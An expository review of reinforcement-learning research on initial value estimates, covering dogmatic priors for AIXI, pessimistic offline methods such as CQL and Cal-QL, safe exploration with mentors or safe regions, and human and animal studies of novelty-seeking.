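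The result does not hold in every problem. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved under general conditions that a discounting learner's beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth. Learning the whole truth was optimal in some of the problems they studied and not in others. Rothschild's seller does as well as possible on average, given its initial beliefs. It accepts a small risk of a permanent mistake because removing that risk would cost more than the seller expects to gain.

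Learning can also stop while the learner is still collecting data. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a seller does not know whether the probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so sales at that price don't show which is correct. Suppose the seller updates its beliefs correctly but sets each price to maximize expected revenue from the next customer alone. If it gives the second formula a probability of exactly 2/3, it charges 1, and its belief never changes again.

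Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts with other beliefs can also approach this price and stop learning. In this example, the seller would lose only about 6% or 8% of revenue, depending on which formula is true. They also describe two modified policies that keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, no matter how many customers arrive.

Keskin and Zeevi study a related learner that estimates an unknown quantity from its data and then acts as if the estimate were certain. They prove that its estimates can settle on a wrong value, and that basing them on a limited window of data can prevent this without any scheduled experiments. This agrees with Denrell and March's finding that unreliable memory weakens the hot stove effect. But Keskin and Zeevi's learner can get informative data from almost any action, while a bandit learner must pull a lever to learn anything about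 it.

### A prior that predicts disaster

Rothschild's seller stops exploring because of bad luck or a moderately pessimistic belief. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that initial beliefs that are pessimistic enough can prevent exploration altogether, even in an agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe. This agent is AIXI, a theoretical model of ideal intelligence that Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no computer can run exactly. It gives each environment an initial probability, updates by Bayes' rule and plans for the highest expected discounted reward.

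Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1 and scale the total to the same range. They then pick any policy that a program can carry out, such as always pulling the first lever, and any threshold above 0, such as 0.01. From these they build a "dogmatic prior", which gives about 1% of the weight to AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments and the remaining 99% to a punishing environment. The punishing environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation.

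While the agent follows the policy, the ordinary mixture and the punishing environment assign the same probabilities to its observations, so nothing it observes can change their weights. Deviating has a value of 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its overall value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, doing so is the only optimal choice.

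In a bandit problem, a prior of this kind can keep AIXI on any lever with an average payout above 0, however much the other levers pay. Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the chosen policy gets only every third digit right, the agent follows it and earns 1/3 per digit, although random guesses would earn 1/2. The agent's beliefs about the policy it follows still converge to the truth, so it can remain wrong only about actions it never takes.

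Leike and Hutter designed the dogmatic prior to cause failure and consider it unnatural, so their proof does not show that an ordinary prior would have the same effect. Excluding such priors is difficult, though. AIXI's usual prior gives more weight to environments that have short programs, so it depends on the programming language. With a threshold of 0.01, a program for an ordinary environment needs only seven more bits in the language that produces the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter know of no accepted definition of a natural programming language for this purpose.

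The problem extends beyond AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not contain the agent's overall mixture, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviations. Leike and Hutter name two exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting digits, because no later punishment can deter it. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it can get from any state to any other in every environment it considers and it looks further and further ahead over time. Such environments have no inescapable states, so no punishment can be permanent.

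Adding exploration to the agent's plan can overcome the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore described in 2013, whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever its prior. But to do this, it has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Its average performance can also approach the optimum if it enters a part of the environment it can never leave, where even the best policy earns very little.

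## When a low initial value is the right choice

BayesExp keeps exploring despite the danger. However, a learner does better with low estimates for whatever it has not tried when it learns offline and cannot explore, or when a single visit can do irreversible harm and may prevent further visits.

### Choosing from a fixed record

Suppose a learner receives a logbook of past lever pulls and has to pick one lever to use from then on. It estimates each lever's value by averaging the recorded payouts, then picks the lever with the highest estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest one tends to be too high. In any logbook, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best lever. Across all the logbooks the learner might have received, the best lever's estimate equals its true value on average. The highest estimate is therefore at least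 that value on average, while the lever it belongs to is worth that value or less.

The error shrinks with more data. If ten levers are all worth 0 and their payouts have a standard deviation of 1, the expected value of the highest average is about 1.54 with one recorded pull of each lever and about 0.15 with 100 pulls of each.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) points out that a learner may choose a bad action only because the record contains so few examples of it. Suppose the best lever has an average reward of 1 and 100 recorded pulls, while 20 other levers have an average reward of 0 and one recorded pull each. The probability that at least one of the 20 has a higher recorded average than the best lever is about 97%. An offline learner cannot try the overrated lever again to correct its estimate, so it acts on the overestimate.

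Bootstrapping spreads the problem through tasks with many states. The Q-learning target for a recorded step includes the highest estimate in the next state, even if that estimate belongs to an action that never appears in the record. If such an action starts at 10 and γ = 0.9, the target for the action leading to it is that action's reward plus 9, no matter how many passes the program makes through the data. In the combination lock, the same mechanism drew the learner to an untried action, and the learner could then find out what it was worth. An offline learner can't try the action, so it ends up with a plan built around an action it has no evidence about. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives such overestimates as a main reason standard methods fail on recorded data.

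### Subtracting the uncertainty

Online methods such as UCB-H add a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate, whereas an offline learner can subtract a penalty that shrinks the same way. If the learner in the logbook example subtracts 3/√N from each lever's average, where N is the lever's number of recorded pulls, the best lever's estimate drops by 0.3, to about 0.7. The estimate for a lever with a single pull drops by 3, so its one payout has to exceed about 3.7 for it to rank above the best lever. The probability that any of the 20 such levers has a payout that high is about 0.2%.

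Jin, Yang and Wang extend this to tasks with many steps with pessimistic value iteration, which starts at the last step of an attempt and works backward. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty Γ. The penalties are chosen so that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its penalty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the method replaces negative results with 0. An action with almost no data therefore usually gets the lowest possible value.

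The reason this works is easiest to see with one state. Let a be the lever the learner chooses, a\* the best lever, Q the true value and Q̂ the recorded average. If no average is off by more than its penalty, then

Q(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q̂(a\*) − Γ(a\*) ≥ Q(a\*) − 2Γ(a\*)

The middle step holds because the learner chose the lever with the highest penalized average, and the other two hold because the penalties are at least as large as the errors. So the learner loses at most twice the penalty on the best lever, or 0.6 in the example, however little data there is on the other levers. Over many steps, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the route that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would take.

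Jin, Yang and Wang prove that, for tasks in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, this guarantee is the best any method can achieve, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The proof assumes that the data come from the task itself, but not that they cover it well. If the data cover the route the best policy takes, quadrupling the number of recorded attempts halves the upper bound on the loss.

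The drawback of a low initial value is that the learner passes over good actions that have little data. If a lever worth 2 has one recorded pull, the learner in the example has a less than 5% chance of preferring it to the lever worth 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explicitly accepts this drawback, noting that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions even though their true value might be high.

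An unnecessarily large penalty worsens the drawbacks of a low initial value. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties proportional to H/√N "overly pessimistic" and recommends basing them on the measured variation, as UCB-B does with its bonus. With H = 10, N = 100 records and a standard deviation of 1, the recommended change reduces the penalty from about 1 to about 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

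### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network does not keep track of how much data supports each of its estimates. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), avoids the need for counts by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

Loss = λ × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The last part is the usual squared error. The added term lowers the estimates for actions that the learner's current policy favors and raises those for actions in the data, with a strength set by λ.

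For a table and a fixed target, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q = target − λ(π/d − 1)

where π is the probability that the policy chooses the action and d is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose the policy chooses equally between two actions, but 90% of the recorded choices are of the first. The first action's estimate ends up 0.44λ above its target, and the second's ends up 4λ below. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimates are 1.78λ below their targets. If an action is missing from the data, no squared error resists the added term, and in a table its estimate would keep falling without limit.

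Kumar and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is very unlikely to exceed its true value, although estimates for individual actions can still be too high. The required λ shrinks as the amount of data grows. In their experiments, CQL often achieved 2 to 5 times the return of earlier offline methods, especially on data from a mixture of behaviors.

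Both methods apply their penalty throughout training, unlike a low initial value. In a table, a low initial value is enough for an action that never occurs in the data, because no update changes it. It does not protect against an action with a single lucky record, because offline programs typically go through the same data many times, and the initial value's influence shrinks with each pass even though the learner still has only one observation. A penalty of 3/√N, where N is the number of observations, would stay at 3.

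Training a network on recorded actions can also raise its estimates for actions missing from the data, so the effect of low initial values may fade. Low initial values still helped in Sun and colleagues' offline experiments.

### Visits that end all learning

When a visit can be fatal, the learner can explore but may not survive. In the earlier example, A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 1 every time if it is the good version and 0 every time if it is the bad one. A learner with γ = 0.99 should try B if the probability p of the good version is above about 1%. Now suppose the bad version destroys the learner, so that it cannot return to A. Trying B is then worth p/(1 − γ), while staying with A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), so the threshold rises to 50% for any γ. A greedy learner with optimistic initial values tries B in both cases.

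Many exploration guarantees exclude this problem by assuming that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) argues that this assumption fails for most physical systems, which would break before exploring much.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine what happens without the assumption. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected reward approaches the best still available from its current position. This standard is lenient in that an agent can meet it even in an inescapable trap. Even so, they prove that with probability 1, such an agent either is destroyed or reaches a point where it no longer has recurring opportunities to cause its own destruction.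 They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent has repeated opportunities to carry out some plan, but does so only n times. Another environment could behave exactly like the real one until the plan's next use, then give the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it never uses the plan again in either and misses the maximum reward in the second. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every plan. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

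The theorem covers BayesExp, and it also makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look less like a defect. Cohen and colleagues call that behavior reasonable, given the risk. But the theorem gives no estimate of how soon the disaster comes, and it applies only if the agent must succeed in every computable environment, including ones that become perfect after the thousandth use of a dangerous plan. A designer can avoid the conclusion by setting a weaker requirement.

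### Planning for the worst case, with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, ask only that an agent eventually do at least as well as a mentor, which could be a person or an existing program known to be safe. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability. It then finds the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

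An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets the mentor choose the action. To decide when, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

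The safety theorem concerns any event that has not yet happened, such as an explosion in a laboratory. One possible world model matches the real world until the event occurs, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of punishing environment to block AIXI's exploration, but here it is useful. Until the event happens, this model fits the observations as well as the true one does. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses something else or leaves the choice to the mentor.

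Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes the event for the first time with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the initial probability of the punishing model. If w is 0.001, a guarantee of 95% requires β to be at least 99.995%. The designers do not need to describe the event or even think of it in advance, which matters because nobody can list every possible disaster. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over a decision falls to 0. It can also do better. If a mentor flips a coin between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 0.5, the agent takes the better action more than half the time.

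The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent's set of models must contain the true world and the mentor's true policy, all actual rewards must exceed some positive minimum, and a program must be able to detect the event within fixed limits on computing time and memory. The theorem allows the mentor to cause the event, so a disaster is unlikely only if the mentor avoids it too. The agent is just as reluctant to cause a harmless or beneficial event of the same kind for the first time. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, since the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

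### Expanding from a safe area

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) replaces the mentor with knowledge about how danger varies. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, starts in a small area it knows to be safe and treats every other state as unsafe until it has evidence to the contrary. Each state has an unknown safety score that must stay above a threshold, and the learner can take noisy measurements of this score in the states it visits. It also knows where every action leads and how quickly the score can change with distance.

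Suppose the learner is confident that the score in its current state is at least 5, the threshold is 2, and the score changes by at most 1 per meter. Then every state within 3 meters must be safe. Before going to one, the learner checks that it can get there and back safely. New measurements raise the lower limits on the scores of nearby states, so the safe area grows.

The algorithm uses lower limits to determine which states are safe to visit. Among these, it uses upper limits to find states where a high measurement would prove further states safe, and visits the one it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner never enters an unsafe state and finds everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

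The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a real map of Martian terrain, 120 by 70 meters, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety limit at 25. Within 525 measurements, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon got stuck, and random exploration attempted an unsafe move. A version that was safe but didn't try to expand its safe area explored only a small part of the reachable area.

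The theorem's guarantee does not cover this test. Its confidence limits would have made the rover very cautious, so Turchetta and colleagues used narrower ones, about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. They also tuned the model of the terrain. The rover left some safe ground near the crater unexplored because it had too little data to be confident that the ground was safe. The learner never visits a safe area that can only be reached by crossing unsafe ground, no matter how much it measures.

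### When a cautious learner starts to act

Once an offline learner can act and collect new data, the main reason for low estimates is gone, provided its mistakes are recoverable. But the estimates are still low. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that systems trained with CQL often got worse at this point. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object, the value estimates were far below the true values after offline training. The success rate fell when online learning began, and it recovered only as the estimates rose to the right scale.

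Suppose offline training assigns an estimate of 2 to an action worth 10 and an estimate of 1 to an action worth 6. Both estimates are too low, but they rank the actions correctly. With α = 0.5, a single exploratory try of the worse action returns its true value of 6 and raises its estimate to 3.5, which reverses the ranking. A greedy learner would then keep choosing the worse action, because its estimate rises toward 6 while the better action's stays at 2.

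Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) limits how far CQL's penalty can lower an estimate. Within the penalty, it replaces the estimate for each of the policy's actions with the larger of that estimate and a reference value, so the penalty stops lowering an estimate once it reaches the reference. The reference is the value of the behavior that produced the data, which the program can calculate from the recorded rewards. If that behavior was worth 7, the good action's estimate should stay at 7 or above, and trying the worse action can no longer make the worse action look better. The good action's estimate is still pessimistic, since its true value is 10, so an action worth 8 could still displace it for a while.

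Nakamoto and colleagues split the regret of each attempt into two parts:

(best possible value − highest estimate) + (highest estimate − value actually obtained)

CQL controls only the error from estimates that are too high, while calibration also limits the error from estimates that are too low.

The comparison of methods covered 11 tasks, some with a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen or a robotic hand. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after online learning, and average regret on a scale where 1 is worst.

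| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, with its penalty kept online | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, with its penalty dropped online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| IQL, another offline method | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Online learning from scratch | none | 4 | 0.96 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Simply dropping the penalty made performance worse on average. It worked as well as Cal-QL on two medium-sized mazes, with final scores of 98, but its final score on two large mazes was 0. Removing the penalty does not correct the low estimates it has already produced, and it removes the protection against new overestimates.

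Calibration mattered most when the data were narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues recorded a scripted robot walking from one fixed point in a maze to another. When a learner trained on this data with CQL began learning online, its performance dropped and never recovered. Cal-QL avoided this drop. With varied data from the same maze, the two methods performed about equally, because CQL's estimates were already on the right scale.

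Later work has not settled how much of the offline training to keep. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (May 2026) still describes a severe early drop as usual when online learning begins, though it does so in its review of earlier work and attributes the drop to the change in the data. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (August 2026) proposed doing without offline value estimates entirely. Its method trains only the policy on recorded data and adds a new critic, the network that estimates values, when online learning starts. The new critic's estimates rose quickly and were more accurate throughout than those of a critic carried over from offline training, whose estimates stayed too low.

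The carried-over critic in that comparison was pessimistic even without an explicit penalty. The paper's explanation is that the data contain many poor attempts, whose low returns spread backward through bootstrapping. A new network's estimates usually start near 0 too, so its advantage is probably that its estimates change faster.

This seems to conflict with Cal-QL's success in keeping its value estimates. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for such differences. They argue that online learning should preserve the policy from offline training or the dataset, whichever is stronger, while leaving the learner free to change. The best method therefore depends on how the two compare. Their predictions strongly agreed with the results in 45 of 63 cases, were the opposite of the results in only three, and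 had no clear match in the other 15. These results are good support for using the framework as a general guide.

### What it takes to relax caution

The methods differ in the evidence they need before a learner treats something unfamiliar as worth trying.

| Method | Needed in advance | Evidence that reduces caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Someone or something that already acts safely | Results of the mentor's actions |
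| Safe expansion | A safe starting area, known effects of actions, a limit on how fast danger changes | Measurements at nearby safe states |
| Relaxed penalty | Recorded data and mistakes the learner can afford | Results of the learner's own actions |

A relaxed penalty requires the least prior knowledge, but it corrects an estimate only after the learner has tried the risky action. That is acceptable in the Cal-QL tasks, where a failed attempt earns nothing and the next one starts afresh. It doesn't help with an action that might destroy the learner, because the learner might not survive to use the result.

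Safe expansion lets the learner gather evidence about the doubtful state without entering it. It works for slopes because the ground at one point is good evidence of what the ground is like a meter away. If danger can appear suddenly, as with a medicine that is harmless at one dose and lethal at a slightly higher one, measurements at safe states justify only very small steps.

A mentor that already knows what lies beyond such gaps can cross them. The learner then needs no rule about how danger varies, but the learner still depends on what the mentor happens to do. If the mentor avoids something harmless out of habit, its actions give no direct evidence that the habit is unnecessary.

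## Attraction to novelty as a high initial estimate of reward

Researchers infer a person's or an animal's initial values from choices and brain activity. Much of this work starts from dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others. Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, describe experiments in which monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when they heard a sound. At first, the monkeys' dopamine cells fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the sound instead. When an expected reward did not come, the cells' activity fell below its usual level.

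The error in a bootstrapped update behaves the same way. Without discounting, it is the reward plus the change in v, the estimate of the reward still to come. Once the sound predicts the juice, v jumps when the sound starts, which produces a positive error, and the juice itself produces none.

New stimuli do not fit this account easily. Dopamine cells also respond to striking new sights and sounds unrelated to reward, usually with a burst followed by a dip. The response fades as the stimulus becomes familiar.

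### A reward for novelty or a high starting value

In an earlier paper, *Dopamine Bonuses*, Kakade and Dayan suggest that these responses carry a bonus that encourages exploration. The bonus could be an extra reward for novelty, which shrinks with familiarity. It could also be a shaping bonus, which by Wiewiora's equivalence amounts to a high initial value.

Suppose a new light comes on for two time steps and no reward follows. If v starts at 1 for both steps, the error is +1 when the light comes on, 0 in the middle and −1 when it goes off. With a step size of 0.3, the errors on the second presentation are +1, −0.3 and −0.7. The errors add up to 0 on every presentation, and they all fade as the learner finds out that the light predicts no reward.

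Now suppose instead v starts at 0 and the learner gets a novelty reward when the light comes on, worth 1 on the first presentation, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. The error is positive each time and no dip cancels it. Over 25 presentations, the learner collects about 3.8 in extra reward.

A high initial estimate and a novelty reward also affect later learning differently. Suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 and a new one pays 0.4. If the new option's estimate starts at 0.7 and the learning rate α is 0.5, two tries lower the estimate to 0.475, and a greedy learner returns to the familiar option. If each try also earns a novelty reward of 0.2, the estimate approaches 0.6, so the learner keeps choosing the worse option until the novelty reward fades. Kakade and Dayan note reports that novelty bonuses made learners search too much.

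The recordings do not establish which kind of bonus the cells carry. A high initial value produces a dip on the first presentation, while a novelty reward produces one only after some learning, and only if the reward lasts longer than one time step. Most recorded responses include a dip, but some have little or none, particularly early in training.

Some bursts may not involve a bonus. In another experiment, monkeys faced two boxes, one that always held food and one that never did. Their dopamine cells responded briefly even when the door of the empty box opened. Kakade and Dayan attribute this to brief confusion about which door has opened. If the food is worth 2, the monkey's estimate is 1 until it can tell which door it is, and then the estimate rises to 2 or falls to 0. A new object that resembles something rewarding might get a high initial estimate in the same way.

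### What a new picture is worth

Unlike the monkeys in these experiments, the 15 adults in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann, Daw and colleagues, 2008) chose between new and familiar things while their brains were scanned. The task was a bandit problem with four landscape photographs as the levers. Each photograph paid £1 with a fixed probability, 33% on average, and otherwise nothing. On a fifth of the 300 trials, another photograph with its own probability replaced one of the four.

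Participants had already seen half of the photographs eight times, without any payouts, and the rest were new to them. Both kinds had the same range of payout probabilities, and participants knew nothing about these for either kind, so the new photographs were no better and no more uncertain than the familiar ones.

Wittmann and colleagues modeled the choices with the usual update rule and a choice rule that favors higher estimates. The model fitted significantly better with separate initial values for new and familiar photographs than with a shared one. The best-fitting initial values averaged 41 pence for new photographs and 37 pence for familiar ones, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. Across people, the difference ranged from −17% to +53% of the familiar value.

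Both averages are above the true average of 33 pence, but each has an error of 7 or 8 pence, so we can't say whether people were optimistic in absolute terms. The difference between the two is more reliable because it compares each person's two values (p = 0.01).

The brain scans were consistent with a high initial value for new photographs. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing reward, followed both the model's ordinary prediction errors and the extra error from the higher initial value. Activity there rose and then fell after participants chose a new photograph, as a high initial value predicts, since a higher expectation leads to a larger disappointment. People with a stronger preference for new photographs also had a stronger novelty signal.

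However, this kind of scan does not measure dopamine directly or show that the activity caused the choices. Menegas and colleagues found in 2017 that dopamine in the ventral striatum did not respond to new cues. Wittmann and colleagues compared only models in which novelty acts through the initial value. Their result shows that new photographs had an advantage, but another kind of bonus might explain it equally well.

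### Drawn to the new, wary of the uncertain

Outside the laboratory, new things are usually uncertain too. *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation* (Cockburn, Man and colleagues, 2021) separated novelty from uncertainty by having 32 people visit 20 imaginary casinos. Each casino had five slot machines, two new and three familiar from earlier casinos. Participants made about 20 choices between pairs of these machines, which paid $1 or nothing. They knew that every casino set its own odds, so they had to learn about the familiar machines from scratch.

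When two machines had about the same expected payout, people tended to choose the newer one but avoid the more uncertain one. The fitted coefficients correspond to choosing the newer machine about 60% of the time and the more uncertain one about 44% of the time. As the end of a casino visit approached, people became less willing to try uncertain machines, which makes sense because they had fewer choices left in which to use what they learned. But their preference for new machines grew. A second experiment with 79 people found the same pattern.

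In the best-fitting model, a familiar machine starts as if it had produced one win and one loss, which gives an estimate of 1/2. A new machine starts with extra imaginary wins. With one extra win, its estimate would start at 2/3 and fall to 1/2 after a real loss, while a familiar machine's estimate would fall to 1/3. The model also adds or subtracts an amount for uncertainty, which depends on how much of the visit remains. Novelty weakens this adjustment, so it hardly affects new machines.

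This explains how the preference for new machines can grow while their initial value stays the same. Suppose an untried familiar machine has an estimate of 0.5 and a new one has 0.55. Early in the visit, uncertainty might add 0.05 to the familiar machine's appeal, making the two equally appealing. Near the end, it might subtract 0.1, lowering the familiar machine to 0.4 while the new one stays at 0.55.

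Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, gave a children's version of the task to 122 people aged 8 to 27. In each of ten rounds, a different creature hid coins in three places, and participants made 15 choices, each between two of the places. From the second round on, one place was new and two were familiar, though each creature had its own favorite hiding places. The table shows what participants chose when the two options had nearly the same expected payout.

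| Age | Chose the newer option | Chose the more uncertain option |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| 13–17 | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| 18–27 | 58.3% | 41.9% |

Attraction to novelty was about the same at every age, while avoidance of uncertainty was stronger in older participants. Children took longer to respond when they chose an uncertain option, so they seem to have noticed the uncertainty without avoiding it. The study compared different age groups rather than following the same people over time, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

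The model comparison supports high initial values less strongly than these percentages seem to. A model with a higher initial value for new hiding places fitted the children best, but only with a probability of 62%. The best model for teenagers and adults had no such increase. New places attracted them because uncertainty counted less against a new place than against a familiar one. Nussenbaum and colleagues also tried a model with both effects, like the one that did best in the casino study, but they could not reliably identify it in simulated data. It is therefore unclear whether adults also had high initial values here.

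### When the new thing is several steps away

In all these tasks, people could reach a new option with a single choice. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people to find a goal picture by moving through ten other pictures. Seven of these formed a route to the goal, and the other three were traps. Participants clicked one of four disks at each picture. On the route, one disk led forward, one did nothing and two led to a trap. In a trap, only one disk led out, and it returned participants to the start of the route.

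Someone clicking at random would need about 10,000 clicks on average to reach the goal. Participants needed 118 on average the first time, although they had no indication of whether they were getting closer.

Xu and colleagues modeled this search with a reward for novelty, defined as

novelty = −ln[(visits to the picture + 1) / (steps so far + 11)]

where 11 is the total number of pictures, including the goal. After 100 steps, a picture the person has never reached has a novelty of 4.7, and one they have visited 40 times has a novelty of 1.0. The model learns separate value estimates for novelty and for ordinary reward. Bootstrapping spreads the novelty values backward, so pictures that lead toward rarely visited ones become attractive too.

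The full model, which also learned faster after surprising events, correctly predicted 51% of the clicks in the first search, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best model with optimistic initial values predicted 36%, and the best one that sought uncertainty predicted 46%. Every version with a novelty reward fitted the first search better than every version with optimistic initial values.

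Xu and colleagues explain that an optimistic learner prefers actions it has seldom taken, whereas a novelty-seeking learner prefers actions that lead to seldom-visited places. In a trap, the optimistic learner therefore has a reason to try all the disks, while the novelty-seeking learner has a reason to leave, even by a disk it has already used many times.

This is good evidence that high initial values are not the whole explanation, but the sample was small. Participants had also seen all the pictures before the search began, so "novelty" here means that a picture had appeared rarely during the search, whereas in Wittmann and colleagues' study it meant that a person had never seen the photograph. Seeking rarely visited pictures was also a good strategy in this task, because the goal lay at the end of the route.

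*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how people explore an environment with a side branch of 50 pictures that had random connections between them and never led directly to a goal. Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. The researchers set the odds so that each person would practically always reach the same goal, which was worth 2 francs for some people, 3 for others and 4 for the rest.

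After finding a goal worth 2 francs, a participant had good reason to look for the other two goals. Of the 57 people in the analysis, those in the 2-franc group searched longest and spent the largest share of their time in the random branch. Their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. People who had found the 4-franc goal had nothing better to look for, but some still explored the random branch.

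The participants were probably not just lost. When they drew a map afterward, at least 75% of them correctly included each link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

The difference between the groups may be smaller than it looks. Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions, taking this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, so excluding them made that group look less exploratory.

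The researchers compared four models that could all start with optimistic initial values. One included no other incentive to explore, and the other three each added one reward, for novelty, surprise or information gained about how the pictures connect. The novelty model fitted best in all three groups, with information gain second overall. This comparison is stronger evidence than the long searches that initial values alone don't explain the behavior, because high initial values could also keep a learner in the branch for a long time. The branch contains 150 actions, three disks at each of 50 pictures.

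In this study, optimism means expecting to find a better goal than the one already found. For the 2-franc group, this expectation was correct. All the models, whichever reward they used, let the strength of exploration depend on the value of the goal found. The evidence that optimism affects exploration therefore comes from the differences between the groups, not from the success of the novelty model. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe that model, which has about 30 parameters, as a summary of behavior that may not reflect how people think.

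### What choices can and cannot separate

A high initial value is hard to distinguish from a bonus that the brain adds at the moment of choice. Suppose each makes a new picture look 4 pence better at first. After three visits with a learning rate of α = 0.3, the effect of the initial value falls to 1.4 pence, while a bonus divided by the square root of one plus the number of visits falls to 2 pence. That difference of 0.6 pence is very hard to detect in choices that are partly random.

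Cockburn and colleagues tested this by simulating choices from both models and trying to identify which model had produced them. They were right 53% of the time for the initial-value model and 57% for the bonus model, barely better than chance.

They therefore turned to the brain scans. If a machine's estimate starts at 0.6 instead of 0.5, a payout of 1 produces an error of 0.4 instead of 0.5. A bonus added only at the moment of choice leaves the error at 0.5. In the two regions they examined, the initial-value model explained activity better in 778 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) and the bonus model in 94.

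That is evidence for a high initial value over a bonus at the moment of choice, but Cockburn and colleagues did not test a novelty reward that enters learning. A novelty reward of 0.1 added to the $1 would raise the error to 0.6, so a comparison of this kind could in principle distinguish it from both a high initial value and a bonus at choice.

Experimenters can better separate attraction to novelty from an uncertainty bonus by looking at choices. They can change the odds of a familiar machine, which makes it uncertain without making it new, or change the number of remaining choices, which changes how useful information is.

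A dopamine response to novelty could reflect either a high initial estimate of reward or a bonus for uncertainty. In *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024) propose a model with two brain pathways. One learns mainly from results that are better than expected, and the other learns mainly from results that are worse. The difference between them represents an option's average reward, and their sum represents how much the reward varies. Dopamine strengthens the first pathway and weakens the second, which makes options with variable rewards more attractive. If a new option triggers extra dopamine, it becomes more attractive even though the estimate of its average reward has not changed.

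Tasks with several steps can distinguish a novelty reward from a high initial value, as the two picture searches did. But a person might use both, or rely on one in a simple bandit problem and the other in a long search. To distinguish an initial value from a bonus added at the moment of choice, researchers could introduce a new picture as an option, then show it many times without letting participants choose it. A bonus based on how often the person has seen the picture should shrink with each showing, while an initial value should stay the same until the first payout.

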